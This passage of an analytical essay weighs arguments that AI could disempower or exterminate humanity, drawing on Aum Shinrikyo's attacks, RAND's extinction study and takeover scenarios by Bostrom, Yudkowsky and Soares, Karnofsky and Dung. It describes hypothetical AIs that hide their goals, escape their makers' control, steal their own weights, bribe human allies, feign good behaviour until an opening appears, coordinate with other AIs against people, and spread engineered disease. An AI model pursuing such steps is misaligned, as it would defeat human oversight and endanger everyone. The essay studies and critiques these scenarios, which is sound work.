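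Beren Millidge answers the point about ownership in *Capital ownership will not prevent human disempowerment*. Before the Industrial Revolution, landowning aristocrats held most of Europe's wealth and political power. They should have been ideally placed to own the factories and railways too, yet within one or two centuries they had become a minor force. Millidge thinks this happened because most of the growth came from new businesses that the old owners did not understand or could not easily buy into. Similarly, a pension fund that tracks the stock market owns shares in today's big companies but in hardly any of the start-ups that may replace them.

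A large head start can disappear quickly this way. Suppose people's existing investments are worth a hundred times as much as new AI-run businesses in which they own no shares. If the old investments grow by 3% a year and the new businesses by 30%, the new businesses will be worth more after about twenty years.

Readers of the essay replied that the heirs of the nobility are still very rich on average. Both sides can be right, since a family can keep its money after its class has stopped running the country. The weaker part of the comparison is that the aristocrats were replaced by industrialists, who, unlike steam engines, could own property. For humans to lose control of wealth altogether, AIs would have to own it, or manage it so completely that the owners' wishes made no difference.

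Owners and officeholders can keep their formal position but lose their power in this way. British laws still need the monarch's assent, but no monarch has refused it since 1708. Reaching that point took a civil war, an execution and a revolution, however, so the example is weak evidence that powerful people lose control without noticing.

Even if Davidson is right, most people would lose their ability to steer the future, though a few would keep it. He thinks this outcome deserves more attention than one in which everyone loses power. The two might feel much the same to someone who owns no shares and holds no office.

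### Law, votes and strikes

Law could spread the gains more widely. *How to Count AIs* (2026) proposes a kind of company, the A-corp, that people would own and that would give AI systems a legal identity. The paper considers the objection that this would speed up gradual disempowerment, and replies that the profits of automation have to go somewhere. Governments could share them out through tax credits or a basic income. For other kinds of disempowerment, the paper relies on politics. This is reasonable as long as politicians still need voters, but Kulveit and colleagues worry that they may stop needing them. A basic income is safest if people secure it while withholding their work can still cause trouble.

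Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that the gradual scenarios describe many ways in which one loss of control leads to another, but hardly any in which people notice and push back. Jedlička expects political movements for and against AI, and perhaps serious conflict between them. He also expects results to differ between places, because the European Union, China and the United States have very different laws and institutions. A loss of control in one of them need not become worldwide.

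His examples show how resistance works and when it might stop working. In 1811 and 1812 the Luddites, English textile workers, smashed the machines that threatened their jobs, and the government sent thousands of soldiers and made machine-breaking punishable by death. Farm labourers who attacked threshing machines in the 1830s had more success, because many farmers put off using the machines for years. In 2023 Hollywood's writers went on strike for five months and won limits on how studios could use AI.

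The writers won because the studios had run out of scripts. If an AI had been able to write scripts that audiences liked just as much, the studios could have waited. Strikes therefore get weaker as machines get better at the work. Riots and elections depend less directly on labour, but their outcomes still depend on whether soldiers will fire and whether officials will count the votes honestly, and machines might take over those jobs too. Jedlička's objection is strongest for the next few years, when resistance could still change which jobs people hand over and on what terms, and much weaker if people have already handed over most of them.

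### How long the limit lasts

Dependence on human servants limits any would-be ruler, including a machine, but only while human labour is needed. That need will probably end at different times for different jobs. An AI that no longer needs accountants may still need electricians, and if the electricians know this, they can bargain for much more than their wages. Nobody knows how long workers will keep this bargaining power, because it depends on robots as well as on the AI's intelligence.

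The power thesis could still be true if machines replaced human servants, since a superintelligence would still owe its power to the tools it commanded. But critics who find the thesis reassuring usually picture servants who can quit, and machines would refuse to serve only if somebody had built them to.

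## How much harm could be done with methods people already have?

According to the risk thesis, a superintelligence could do nothing worse than a very powerful person or group could. How reassuring this is depends on how much harm such people can do. The closest real case to the film villain is Shoko Asahara, a partly blind yoga teacher in Tokyo who had money, scientists, a secret weapons factory and thousands of followers. He wanted to hasten the end of the world, and his followers killed about thirty people.

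### Aum Shinrikyo

Asahara's sect, Aum Shinrikyo, grew out of a yoga school he founded in the 1980s. By 1995 it had 40,000 to 60,000 members, most of them in Russia, according to most of the officials and experts interviewed for the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations' *Global Proliferation of Weapons of Mass Destruction* (1995). Olson's *Aum Shinrikyo* (1999) puts the number at 20,000 to 40,000. The Japanese government estimated the sect's assets at about $1 billion. Members handed over their savings, and the sect also ran noodle restaurants, extorted money from towns and sold bottles of Asahara's bath water for $20. It had ministries modelled on those of the Japanese state, and more than 300 people worked in its science ministry. Followers in the armed forces warned the sect when the police were planning a raid.

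In June 1994 members of the sect released nerve gas near the homes of three judges who seemed likely to rule against it in a property dispute, eventually killing eight people. In March 1995 they attacked five trains on the Tokyo subway, eventually killing 14 people and injuring nearly 3,800. Most of the sect's other victims were critics and members who had tried to leave. The sect also attempted biological attacks, none of which is known to have killed anyone. *The 1984 Rajneeshee Bioterrorism Attack* counts ten that failed. By comparison, Anders Breivik, a Norwegian with no organisation, killed 77 people in one day in 2011 with a bomb and guns.

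Nehorayoff, Ash and Smith (2016) blame Aum Shinrikyo's poor results on unchallenged fantasies, ideological constraints and capricious leaders. Bleek's *Revisiting Aum Shinrikyo* gives examples, drawing on interviews with imprisoned members. Some members went to Serbia to search Nikola Tesla's papers for an earthquake machine. In 1990 the sect dismantled its weapons laboratories because it expected a police raid, and it revived the biological programme two years later, apparently on a whim of Asahara's.

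The staff were another weakness. Olson says the sect was good at recruiting graduates, but most were young and inexperienced, and it failed to hire the Russian weapons engineers it wanted. An accident closed its main factory months before the subway attack. Shortly before that attack, a member assigned to prepare a different attack at a Tokyo station deliberately left the devices empty. Only about a dozen people in Asahara's inner circle carried out attacks, while others helped, often without knowing what they were helping with. Keeping the group this small protected the secret but left few people in a position to notice a mistake.

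An AI in Asahara's place would presumably have been more patient and more expert, and would not have spent time searching for earthquake machines. But it would still have had to rely on the man who left the devices empty. An AI that only advised Asahara might have made less difference, because he changed his plans on a whim and could have ignored good advice.

The police's handling of the case is not very reassuring, though. In 1993 neighbours complained of a foul smell after one of the failed attacks. Officers took samples but did not have them tested until after the subway attack, nearly two years later. Bleek thinks the sect failed as much because it bungled as because the task was hard, and that a later group might bungle less.

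### Could AI supply the expertise?

Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reports that when its journalists ask AI leaders in private what worries them most, almost all name a deadly pathogen made with AI's help. Axios calls this plausible but not likely.

The best experiment on the question so far is Hong, Kleinman and colleagues' *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026). In summer 2025, they gave 153 people with hardly any laboratory experience eight weeks in a well-equipped laboratory. The participants had to work out for themselves how to do five tasks that resemble the stages of making a virus, using a harmless virus. Half had only the internet, while the other half could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the usual safety filters.

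Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) and five of the 76 without it (6.6%) completed the three central tasks. That difference could easily be chance. The AI group got further at 21 of the 22 steps that Hong and colleagues tracked. Pooling all the tasks, they estimated that AI made success at a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any AI model.

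So few people finished that the trial could have missed a real effect. If AI had doubled the odds of completing the central tasks, the researchers would have had only about a 36% chance of detecting it. The trial also tested only beginners, using models that are now well over a year old. Hong and colleagues warn against using it as a worst-case estimate. But the trial was easier than real life in one respect, because the researchers supplied the laboratory and materials, which a real plotter would have to get without attracting attention.

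Brent and McKelvey (2025), in *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, argue that safety assessments rely too heavily on plotters lacking the tacit, unwritten knowledge that laboratory work requires. One of their examples is a Norwegian ultranationalist who managed the complex chemistry of making a bomb. But Bleek, writing about Aum, found that tacit knowledge matters more for work with living organisms than for chemistry, so the bomb-maker's success may be a poor guide to biology.

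Anthropic has judged more recent models against two thresholds. The lower one concerns help with known kinds of chemical or biological weapon, and in its September 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5.5, Anthropic treats that model as having reached it. The higher one concerns new kinds of weapon, and in November Anthropic judged that Claude Mythos 5.2 had not crossed it. Zvi Mowshowitz agreed in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, but doubted that such tests would reveal a sudden jump in ability before it happened.

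The lower threshold is the one that matters for the deflationary view, because known weapons are among the methods people already have. Reaching it does not contradict the 2025 trial, which tested older models on beginners. We also can't infer from it how likely an attack is. GovAI's *Dual Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* points out that somebody still has to turn the results of such tests into an estimate of risk. If AI doubled a group's chance of success, the added risk would depend on how many groups were trying.

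### Recipes for ruin

Aum needed a billion dollars and hundreds of staff to carry out its attacks. The physicist Michael Nielsen worries that science could eventually make it cheap to do much greater harm. In *How to be a wise optimist about science and technology?* (2024), he asks whether anyone will ever discover a "recipe for ruin", meaning simple, inexpensive instructions that a small group with ordinary education and resources could follow to do catastrophic damage to humanity.

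Nobody knows of such a recipe today, but Nielsen thinks this is weak evidence that none exists. Before the discoveries of twentieth-century physics, nobody would have guessed that two lumps of metal, each light enough for one person to carry, could destroy a city. Even during the Second World War, Admiral William Leahy, who had taught physics and chemistry and knew the US Navy's weapons well, insisted that the atomic bomb would never go off. Atomic bombs turned out to be very hard to make, but Nielsen worries that the next surprise of this kind may not be.

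The recipe's low cost matters because so many people could use it. If only one adult in a hundred million wanted to, that would still be about sixty people, and any one of them could succeed without persuading, paying or commanding anyone else.

Whether a discovery is a recipe for ruin also depends on what people have already discovered. A disease that would devastate one population may hardly affect an immune one. Nielsen therefore doesn't treat ruin as a fixed property of the laws of nature, though he thinks some recipes might be almost impossible to defend against. He expects, but doesn't claim to have shown, that people will eventually find one if research continues under present institutions, and that superintelligence would make this happen sooner. In his experience, physicists and chemists tend to find this more believable than economists do, because they have a stronger sense of how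 much about the physical world may still be undiscovered.

Nielsen would find it hard to give a detailed argument. If he could describe a route to catastrophe step by step, finding it would not require a superhuman mind, and publishing it would be reckless. This difficulty is real, but it makes his view hard to test, and sceptics can fairly ask why they should accept it.

Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) divides experts' fears into two kinds, that people will use powerful AI as a weapon and that they will lose control of it. Nielsen thinks this distinction matters less than how much power the system gives to whoever directs it. A perfectly obedient machine could do enormous damage if a sect like Aum controlled it. If a recipe for ruin exists, the risk thesis is not reassuring, because a handful of people could do as much harm as a superintelligence.

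### RAND's search for a way to kill everyone

In 2025 the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, published *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence*. Michael Vermeer, who led the project, describes it in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*. He and two colleagues hypothesized that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI was conclusively an extinction threat, then tried to disprove this. They asked whether an AI could kill everyone, not whether it would want to, and they did not count disasters that left some people alive to rebuild.

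They found no plausible way for an AI to kill everyone with nuclear weapons. They considered a government that gives AI a part in its nuclear decisions, an AI that tricks leaders into launching, and one that gains control of the weapons without permission. Even if an AI fired all of the world's approximately 12,000 warheads, some people would probably survive, because people live in so many different places. The explosions would put less ash into the air than the meteor that wiped out the dinosaurs, and there are too few warheads to contaminate all the world's farmland.

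Vermeer's team took pandemics more seriously. A disease that killed 99.99% of people would leave more than 800,000 alive, and a few thousand might be enough for the species to recover. Some communities would cut themselves off as soon as they understood the danger, so the AI would have to reach them later or kill them in some other way. The team could not tell whether this was a likely route to extinction, but could not rule it out.

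In the last scenario, someone deliberately heats the planet. Ordinary climate change would not kill everyone, since people could move towards the poles. However, some industrial gases trap far more heat than carbon dioxide, and the team concluded that enough of them would leave nowhere for people to live. The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025) quotes the report's description of this as "a true extinction threat" and a possible refutation of the team's hypothesis. But whoever tried it would have to make hundreds of millions of tonnes of gas without international monitors noticing, and the team was unsure how AI would help.

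An attacker could also combine these methods, and people who survived one catastrophe would be more vulnerable to the next. But the team did not think any of the scenarios could cause extinction by accident. An AI would need to have extinction as its goal, gain control of the relevant physical systems, persuade or deceive people long enough to succeed, and keep running without people to maintain it. Vermeer says it would fail if it lacked any of these.

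RAND's judgement on heating counts against the comforting version of the risk thesis, because making gases in factories is a method people already have. A human organisation might in principle be able to cause extinction this way too, although it would face the same problem of hiding the work. Vermeer accordingly recommends fewer nuclear weapons, tighter limits on the most powerful greenhouse gases and better monitoring for new diseases, all of which would help against a machine or a human attacker.

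### Who would mend the machines?

The hardest of RAND's requirements for an AI that relies on human servants is to keep operating without people, because its servants would be among the dead. A data centre needs electricity, cooling and a supply of new chips. Power stations need fuel and repairs, and chip factories need materials and parts from many countries. RAND expects that if enough people died, the infrastructure AI now depends on would "almost certainly shut down".

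In the pandemic scenario, even an AI that did not care about its own survival would have to keep running long after the first deaths to find isolated survivors, and it could not do that without electricity. A human sect whose members were willing to die would have the same difficulty. Heating the planet may be a partial exception, since the greenhouse gases would remain in the air for hundreds or thousands of years after the machines had stopped.

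Selectorate theory suggests that an AI that needed human workers would mainly have reason to protect those workers. Suppose it needed ten million people for its power stations, mines and factories, and another forty million to feed, house and care for them. Together they would be about 0.6% of people now alive. The true number could be much higher, because making advanced chips takes a large part of the world economy. But even if the AI needed a billion people, it could do without the other seven billion. It would also have no need to let the workers govern themselves. The upkeep problem is therefore a good argument against extinction, a weak one against mass deaths, and no argument against disempowerment.

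Even the argument against extinction would fail if robots could do the work. A separate RAND paper says that artificial general intelligence combined with agile, dexterous robots could create serious vulnerabilities, but that the benefits of advanced robots probably outweigh the risks. The robots would need to maintain the whole chain of production, including the factories that make more robots. Being able to repair a generator would not be enough if people still had to make the robots' motors.

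### Control first

The Existential Risk Observatory, which studies threats to humanity's survival, thinks Vermeer's team asked the wrong question. Its *Yes RAND, AI Could Really Cause Human Extinction* (2025) argues that conquerors rarely kill everyone in the territory they want. In May 1940 German bombers killed about 1,150 people in Rotterdam, roughly one in 8,000 of the Dutch population, and the Netherlands surrendered. Once an AI was in control, it could kill everyone by any method, however slow.

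One reader replied that RAND deliberately limited its study to ways of causing extinction, and that being in control does not make a nuclear weapon more lethal. The Observatory's side answered that a ruler can order part of a population to kill another part, as happened in many past genocides. A ruler without rivals could also gradually solve the upkeep problem by having people build the machines that would replace them.

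Taking control could indeed require far fewer deaths than causing extinction, but Rotterdam is a misleading measure of how few. The Dutch surrendered because a German army was already fighting its way through their country and threatened to bomb another city. An AI would need a force that frightened people as much, and the figure of one death in 8,000 doesn't include what it would take to get one. The conquest also lasted only five years, until armies from outside the Netherlands defeated Germany.

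### What dictators have done, and for how long

Dictatorships show how much harm a ruler can do with control and ordinary methods. The Khmer Rouge, who ruled Cambodia from 1975 to 1979 with very little modern technology, caused the deaths of between 1.5 and 2 million of the country's roughly 8 million people through executions, forced labour and hunger. If a world government killed the same share of its subjects, more than 1.5 billion people would die, well above the billion deaths that Bill Gates warned of. Deaths on that scale would therefore require no new method of killing, but they would require power over more people than any human government has ever ruled.

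A ruler can cause mass death without intending it. The famine that followed Mao Zedong's attempt to rapidly industrialise China killed perhaps 30 million people between 1959 and 1961, though estimates range from about 15 million to 55 million. Local officials had exaggerated their harvests to please their superiors, and the state took grain that the villages needed to survive. An AI that received false reports from frightened subordinates could make the same mistake.

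Some dictatorships last much longer than others. The Khmer Rouge ruled for less than four years and the Nazis for twelve. The Soviet Communist Party ruled for 74 years, and the Kim family has ruled North Korea since 1948, so most North Koreans have lived their whole lives without any say over their future.

Rulers have most to fear from the people close to them. The political scientist Milan Svolik studied 303 dictators who lost power by unconstitutional means between 1946 and 2008, and found that coups removed 205 of them and popular uprisings removed 32. A ruler whose guards and officials were loyal machines would be much safer from coups, even if he had used one to take power.

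A dictatorship usually survives the dictator's death, but it often treats people differently afterward. Andrea Kendall-Taylor and Erica Frantz looked at 79 dictators who died in office between 1946 and 2014, and found that the regime survived in 92% of cases. Within weeks of Stalin's death in 1953, his successors announced an amnesty that freed more than a million prisoners. After Mao died in 1976, the party stayed in power but abandoned his collective farms within a few years. A machine that did not age would give its subjects no such relief unless someone changed its goals or it changed its mind.

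The worst of these regimes also had neighbours. Cambodians could flee to Thailand, and a Vietnamese invasion drove the Khmer Rouge from power. A dictatorship that covered the whole world would leave nowhere to flee to and no foreign army to defeat it. It would also have far more people to watch and many more officials to keep loyal. Mao's China, the most populous dictatorship up to that time, governed a little over a fifth of humanity, and its leaders could not find out how much grain their villages had grown.

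## Which arguments for catastrophe survive if the deflationary view is right?

A world dictatorship could do enormous harm with methods that rulers already use, but no ruler has ever gained that much power. The best-known arguments for an AI catastrophe are attempts to explain how a machine could gain it. Some assume a machine that can do what no human organisation can, so they fail if the deflationary view is right. Others require only that the machine be as capable as a good professional and able to run in enough copies.

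### Bostrom's takeover scenario

In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom describes an AI takeover scenario in four phases. First, researchers build an AI that helps to improve AI systems. Second, the AI becomes good enough to do most of the work of improving itself, and its abilities then grow very fast. Third, it makes a long-term plan, behaves well and, if necessary, escapes from its owners' control. Fourth, it acts in the open, perhaps starting by killing the people who could oppose it.

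Bostrom lists six abilities that would help: improving its own intelligence, planning, manipulating people, hacking, inventing technology and making money. *Superintelligence 8*, another set of reading-group notes on the book, points out that he calls such an ability a "superpower" only if it substantially exceeds the combined ability of the rest of civilisation. An AI that hacked better than any intelligence agency would not have a hacking superpower if all the world's security experts together could keep it out.

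This standard is even higher than Google DeepMind's, which compares a machine with tens of thousands of experts. The story also contradicts the power thesis, because the AI begins as laboratory software that controls almost nothing and gets the rest by being clever. The computer scientist Ernest Davis doubts that intelligence turns into power so reliably. Brains grew far more in our animal ancestors than in the last step to humans, but that earlier growth brought no comparable gain in power. Bostrom expects a superintelligence to compare with us as we do with mice, and Davis asks whether it might be more like an elephant compared with a mouse.

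If the plan works, the AI has what Bostrom calls a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough for complete world domination. Katja Grace (2014), in *Superintelligence 7*, explains that gaining this advantage depends on the gap between the leading project and the next one. In past technological races, the gap was usually a few months to a few years. Suppose it is six months. If AI takes ten years to go from human level to superintelligence, the second project will be 95% of the way there when the first arrives. If AI takes three months, the second project will not have reached human level by then.

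Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who wrote part of Grace's notes, thinks the slower case is more likely because new technologies normally spread, and a small group with a better one still does less research than everyone else combined. In 2014, he estimated that a team with a budget of $1 billion would need to become about 10,000 times as productive to outcompete the rest of the world. A project that spends $50 billion a year would still need to become 200 times as productive to reach the same output.

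One of Grace's readers objected that the project would not have to outproduce the world if it could steal from others or only had to beat a few armies. Christiano replied that AI looked better suited to production than to war, and governments were more likely to seize a rich AI company than to lose their property to it. Grace adds that an AI could do more than all of humanity and still have no decisive advantage, because its copies might work for thousands of different owners.

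Two parts of Bostrom's argument do not need a superhuman mind. One is about willingness to use power. From 1945 to 1949 the United States was the only country with nuclear weapons, and Bostrom thinks it may have been able to dominate the world. Another of Grace's readers doubts this, since the Soviet Union had already survived losing much of its territory, army and industry to Germany. In any case, the Americans did not try. Dialogue Review's *Superintelligent takeover* summarises Bostrom's reasons for thinking that an AI might try. Few people would stake everything they own on an even chance of doubling it, but an AI that always wanted more might take the bet. Human plotters also have to worry that some of them will turn on the others, while a single machine would not have this problem. So an AI with no more power than America had in 1946 could be more dangerous than America was.

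The other part is about what happens after a takeover. Bostrom argues that a patient, united power with no rivals could eventually spread through much of the reachable universe, even if it were no more capable than humanity is now. So once an AI had control, ordinary abilities might be enough to decide the long-term future. But keeping control could be difficult. EA Forum's *Decisive strategic advantage* notes that domination may be much harder than destruction, because the ruler may also have to be safe from attacks that nobody has invented yet.

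### An AI called Sable

Yudkowsky and Soares tell a more detailed story in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). A fictional company called Galvanic runs its new AI, Sable, overnight on 200,000 chips to work on famous mathematical problems such as the Riemann hypothesis. Sable concludes that it could pursue its own aims better if the company did not control it, and hides this conclusion. Later it steals a copy of itself, obtains money online and recruits workers, many of whom don't know who employs them.

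Sable then spreads an engineered virus that gives vast numbers of people cancer. The survivors depend on AI to design their treatments, and they build robots to do the work of those who are sick or dead. Once the machines can manage without people, Sable makes itself far more intelligent and develops technology that nobody has today. Everyone dies as its industry takes over the planet.

Much of the story requires only human-level methods. Criminals already steal money and software, and Sable gains its hold on institutions by being useful in an emergency. The virus is a harder case, because making it would take research that no one has done, and laboratory tests would slow that research for a machine too. The final leap in intelligence and technology clearly requires the strong view. Without that leap, the story could stop when machines do most of the work and the remaining people depend on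 them. That outcome would still involve mass deaths followed by disempowerment. Whether extinction came next would depend on how well the robots could maintain themselves.

Yudkowsky and Soares are confident about how events would end but not about this particular route, much as a beginner playing a strong chess program can expect to lose without being able to predict the moves. But this confidence also relies on the strong view. A chess program starts with the same pieces as its opponent, and even the best program cannot beat a beginner if it starts with only its king. On the deflationary view, a newly built superintelligence would be in roughly that position.

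Another premise of their argument is that companies cannot yet reliably give an AI the goals they intend. This premise does not depend on how intelligent the AI is compared with large organisations, so a person can accept it along with the whole deflationary view.

### Millions of ordinary minds

Holden Karnofsky, who now works at Anthropic, wrote the best-known argument for catastrophe that doesn't assume superintelligence. In *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, he briefly repeats Bostrom's case and then sets it aside. He assumes an AI that can do whatever a person can do by working remotely from a computer, but nothing more.

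Such an AI would cost far more to train than to run, so its makers could run a huge number of copies on the computers they had used to train it. The copies could earn money, rent more computers and find ways to use them more efficiently, which would allow still more copies. Karnofsky compares them to a population of highly skilled people on another planet, almost as large as ours and growing fast, who want to bring down our civilisation and have only the internet to do it with. He thinks we should worry about the AIs for the same reason we should worry about those people, which is that they could defeat us, by which he means kill everyone, enslave them or lock them up.

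People could still switch the computers off, so the copies would need somewhere safe to run. Karnofsky suggests that they could use bribes, threats or promises of good treatment later to recruit human allies, who would rent buildings and servers in their own names. Or the copies could stay on a company's servers and pretend to be doing the company's work. He expects them to behave well in the meantime, as people in an unhappy country mostly do until they see a real chance of overthrowing the government.

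*Holden Karnofsky on how AIs might take over* (Wiblin and Harris 2023) is an interview about the same idea, again with AIs that are no smarter than humans. The argument is compatible with the kind thesis, because the copies think as people do, and with the power thesis, because the AIs win through the computers, money and allies they command. But it contradicts the risk thesis, because no human group has ever had hundreds of millions of members who work without pay and all want the same thing.

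Karnofsky asks readers to suppose that "for some weird reason" AI systems consistently work together to overthrow humanity. He argues here only that the copies could succeed, not that they would want to.

### How many copies could there be?

A rough calculation shows where Karnofsky's huge population comes from. A language model has N parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, and learns from D tokens, which are words or parts of words. To produce one token, a computer does about one multiplication and one addition for each parameter, or 2N operations. Learning from a token takes about three times as many, because the computer must also work out how to adjust every parameter. Training on all D tokens therefore takes about 6ND operations.

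If the company then uses the same computers for the same length of time to run the model, it gets 6ND ÷ 2N = 3D tokens. The size of the model cancels out because a bigger model takes proportionally more compute both to train and to run.

Suppose D is 15 trillion tokens, about the number Meta used to train its Llama 3 models in 2024, and training takes 90 days. In another 90 days, the same computers could produce 45 trillion tokens, or about 5.8 million every second. If each AI worker produces 10 tokens a second, that would be about 580,000 workers. Working day and night, they would put in as many hours as 2.4 million people with a 40-hour week.

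These inputs are illustrative. Ten tokens a second is faster than most people talk, but a current model may write thousands of tokens of reasoning before a short answer. Chips are usually less efficient at generating tokens than at training on them, which would also lower the number. On the other hand, a large AI company has many more chips than it uses to train a single model.

Karnofsky's figure is about 300 million copies running for a year. He assumes that training takes 10³⁰ operations and that each copy needs 10¹⁴ operations a second, so the computation used for training would provide 10¹⁶ seconds of work, or a little over 300 million years. The 580,000 workers would do about 143,000 years of work in their 90 days, so Karnofsky's copies would do about 2,200 times as much. There are only about 550 times as many copies as workers because he spreads the work over a year instead of 90 days.

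The gap comes from how much training the AI needs. At 10 tokens a second, Karnofsky's assumptions are equivalent to training a model on about 33,000 trillion tokens, which is 2,200 times 15 trillion. He took those assumptions from a report by Ajeya Cotra that used the human brain to estimate how much computing a human-level AI would require. If the computing needed to run each copy is fixed, an AI that takes more computing to train can be run in more copies afterwards, because its makers will have needed more computers to train it. If training a human-level AI takes less computing than Karnofsky assumes, the first population of copies will be smaller than he expects.

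This matters considerably to his argument. Three hundred million is about 6% of the world's working-age population and, by his count, more than a hundred times the size of the American armed forces. The smaller figure is roughly the population of Wyoming. A group of that size could be a formidable company or secret service, but it would be too small to outnumber a civilisation. It would have to double about nine times to reach 300 million. Better software might provide some of those doublings in secret, but the rest would require people to make chips and build power stations.

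### Dung's five premises

The philosopher Leonard Dung published an argument in 2024 that AI will permanently disempower humanity by 2100. It has five premises, and each one takes the earlier ones for granted:

1. By 2100, people will be able to build AI that is capable of disempowering humanity.
2. If they can build it, they will.
3. If they build it, at least one such system will have goals that its designers did not want.
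4. At least one of those systems will try to disempower humanity.
5. It will succeed.

The conclusion follows from the premises, so anyone who rejects it has to say which premise is false. Dung also suggests using the argument to set a minimum probability for its conclusion. Someone who gives each of the first four premises an 80% chance, assuming the earlier ones are true, gets about 41% for all four, while 50% each gives about 6%. The fifth premise hardly affects the result, because Dung calls an AI "capable" of disempowering humanity only if it would succeed when it tried.

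Under this definition, most of the disagreement about superintelligence is about the first premise. Dung does not think that premise requires superintelligence. He thinks an AI could satisfy it by surpassing people in some areas that bring power, such as research, military strategy, hacking or persuasion. The AI would also have the advantages of speed and copying, and people would voluntarily give it control of important systems. A critic who accepts the power thesis could agree with all this and say that the danger comes mainly from people giving the AI control.

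Dung considers extinction the most likely kind of disempowerment. An AI could use the land and materials that people depend on, and he sees little reason for it to keep people alive if it does not rely on their labour. On the deflationary view it does rely on their labour, so it has a reason to keep them alive, at least until machines can do the work. RAND's researchers likewise concluded that an AI could cause extinction only if it could keep running without people.

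The second and third premises create a difficulty for the first. Dung expects many companies, countries and eventually private citizens to be able to build such systems, which makes it more likely that one will go wrong. But if there are many powerful systems, the one that goes wrong needs to be much more capable than its rivals to defeat everyone. Dung replies that we cannot count on well-behaved systems appearing first or being able to stop the others.

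For the fourth premise, he argues that power is useful for almost any goal, as money is. In *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, the philosopher Adam Bales finds that this depends a lot on how broad the goal is. An AI that has to advise on one share purchase in the next minute has no use for control of a government, but an AI that wants to make as much money as possible, with no limit or deadline, might well.

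Bales also describes a "Goldilocks zone" in which an AI can control people and still has something to gain from their work or to fear from their anger. A weaker AI cannot control people, and one strong enough to do everything for itself gains little from controlling them. If such a zone exists, the deflationary view implies that a superintelligence would be in it and stay there. The natural worst case on that view is therefore a ruler that keeps people alive and makes them work. But Bales doubts that force would always be the best way to get this work, since an AI might get it more cheaply and safely by paying for it.

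The arguments about AI-enabled coups and gradual disempowerment also survive the deflationary view. *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI* points out that "gradual" may still mean only a few years. The table compares all six arguments.

| Argument | Premise about intelligence | Worst outcome it supports |
|---|---|---|
| Bostrom's takeover scenario | Strong view: the AI surpasses the rest of civilisation combined at some important tasks | Extinction |
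| Yudkowsky and Soares's story | Mostly human-level methods at first, but the strong view for the ending | Extinction, or mass deaths and disempowerment without the ending |
| Karnofsky's copies | Human level, in enormous numbers | Disempowerment, or extinction if machines can maintain themselves |
| Dung's five premises | Better than people in some areas that bring power | Disempowerment, or extinction if the AI does not need human labour |
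| AI-enabled coups | Good enough to replace the people a plotter would need | Disempowerment of nearly everyone by a few people |
| Gradual disempowerment | Good and cheap enough to replace people in most roles | Disempowerment |

### Would the AIs be on the same side?

The arguments that survive depend more on AIs' goals than on their intelligence. The AI copies in Karnofsky's argument are dangerous as a group only if they act together, and copies with selfish goals or different owners might not.

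Karnofsky considers the objection that companies and governments with their own AIs would balance each other. He replies that this would not help if the AIs had more in common with one another than with people, because the outcome would then depend on how many AIs there are and what they control. His reply holds if the AIs coordinate, but it does not show that they would. Systems from one company might share a bad goal because they had the same training, but systems from five companies would need either the same training accident to happen five times or some way to strike a deal.

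If the AIs did not strike a deal with each other, people would have allies. Bales points out that people under attack would use whatever AI they still controlled, and that even a somewhat weaker system would narrow the gap between them and their attackers. People might also side with some independent AIs against others. A computational physicist who doubts that AI will end the world imagines a thousand safe systems ready to stop each dangerous one. In that case it would not matter how capable AI became, as long as the safe systems kept up with the dangerous ones.

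An alliance with an AI could end badly, as the Tlaxcalans' alliance with Cortés did. An AI that defended people against a rival would have good reasons to do so during the war, but people would also need it to have a reason to hand back control afterwards.

Grace observes that governments have so far contained companies, which supports the sceptics. Karnofsky could answer, as Yudkowsky does, that companies depend on people who would refuse to destroy the world, and that copies of an AI might not refuse. This answer holds only if Karnofsky's assumption about the copies' goals is right.

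### Plans that go wrong

Other sceptics think takeover stories make difficult work look easy. One critic notes that the number of academic papers published each year has grown more than a hundredfold in about seventy years, but scientific progress has not obviously accelerated. A few million AI researchers might not speed it up much either. Making things is also slow. The F-35 fighter took about fifteen years from the first designs to large-scale production, and the aircraft carrier *Gerald R. Ford* took about ten years to build and fit out.

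A reader replied that effort matters in many industries, where costs fall predictably as companies invest more. AIs could also think and communicate faster than human scientists, so ideas that normally take years to spread might spread in days. These replies make faster research plausible, but faster research would not by itself produce an aircraft carrier. The objection is therefore strongest against scenarios in which an AI needs new weapons, and weaker against those in which it takes over existing ones.

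The same critic doubts that an AI could inspire loyalty through a screen the way Napoleon did in person. It could hire someone to be its public face, but it would then depend on that person to keep its followers loyal. If it won its own territory, governments could blockade it.

The computational physicist says that to take over the world, an AI would have to both want to and be able to. Most discussion concerns the first condition, but he thinks the second is much harder to meet. A plan for world domination would probably contain steps that nobody can calculate in advance, so the AI would have to experiment, make mistakes and risk discovery. It might also have odd blind spots. Bobby Fischer was world chess champion and believed absurd conspiracy theories, which he never had to give up to play chess well. Nobody will train an AI by letting it practise conquering the world, so its mistakes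 about how to do that might also go uncorrected.

For these reasons he expects failed attempts before any successful one. An AI trying to take over may also have to hurry, because its makers will soon replace it with a newer model that has different goals. People would learn from every failure, and after a serious attack governments might impose strict rules or ban such systems.

One reader of his argument replied that if one AI fails to destroy the world, people will build a more capable one. This disagreement greatly affects the total risk. Suppose the first attempt has a 1% chance of success. If people learn nothing from failures and the chance stays at 1%, a hundred attempts have a 63% chance of producing at least one success. If every failure halves the next attempt's chance, the total never goes above about 2%, however many attempts there are. If AI improves faster than defences do,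 the total could be much higher than 63%.

Dung doubts that people would get useful warnings. An AI able to do serious damage might also work out that it should wait, and the companies building AI would have strong financial reasons to carry on after a disaster. Past disasters do not settle the question. The Japanese police overlooked one of Aum Shinrikyo's failed attacks but took the sect far more seriously after the subway attack.

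### Zvi Mowshowitz's polls

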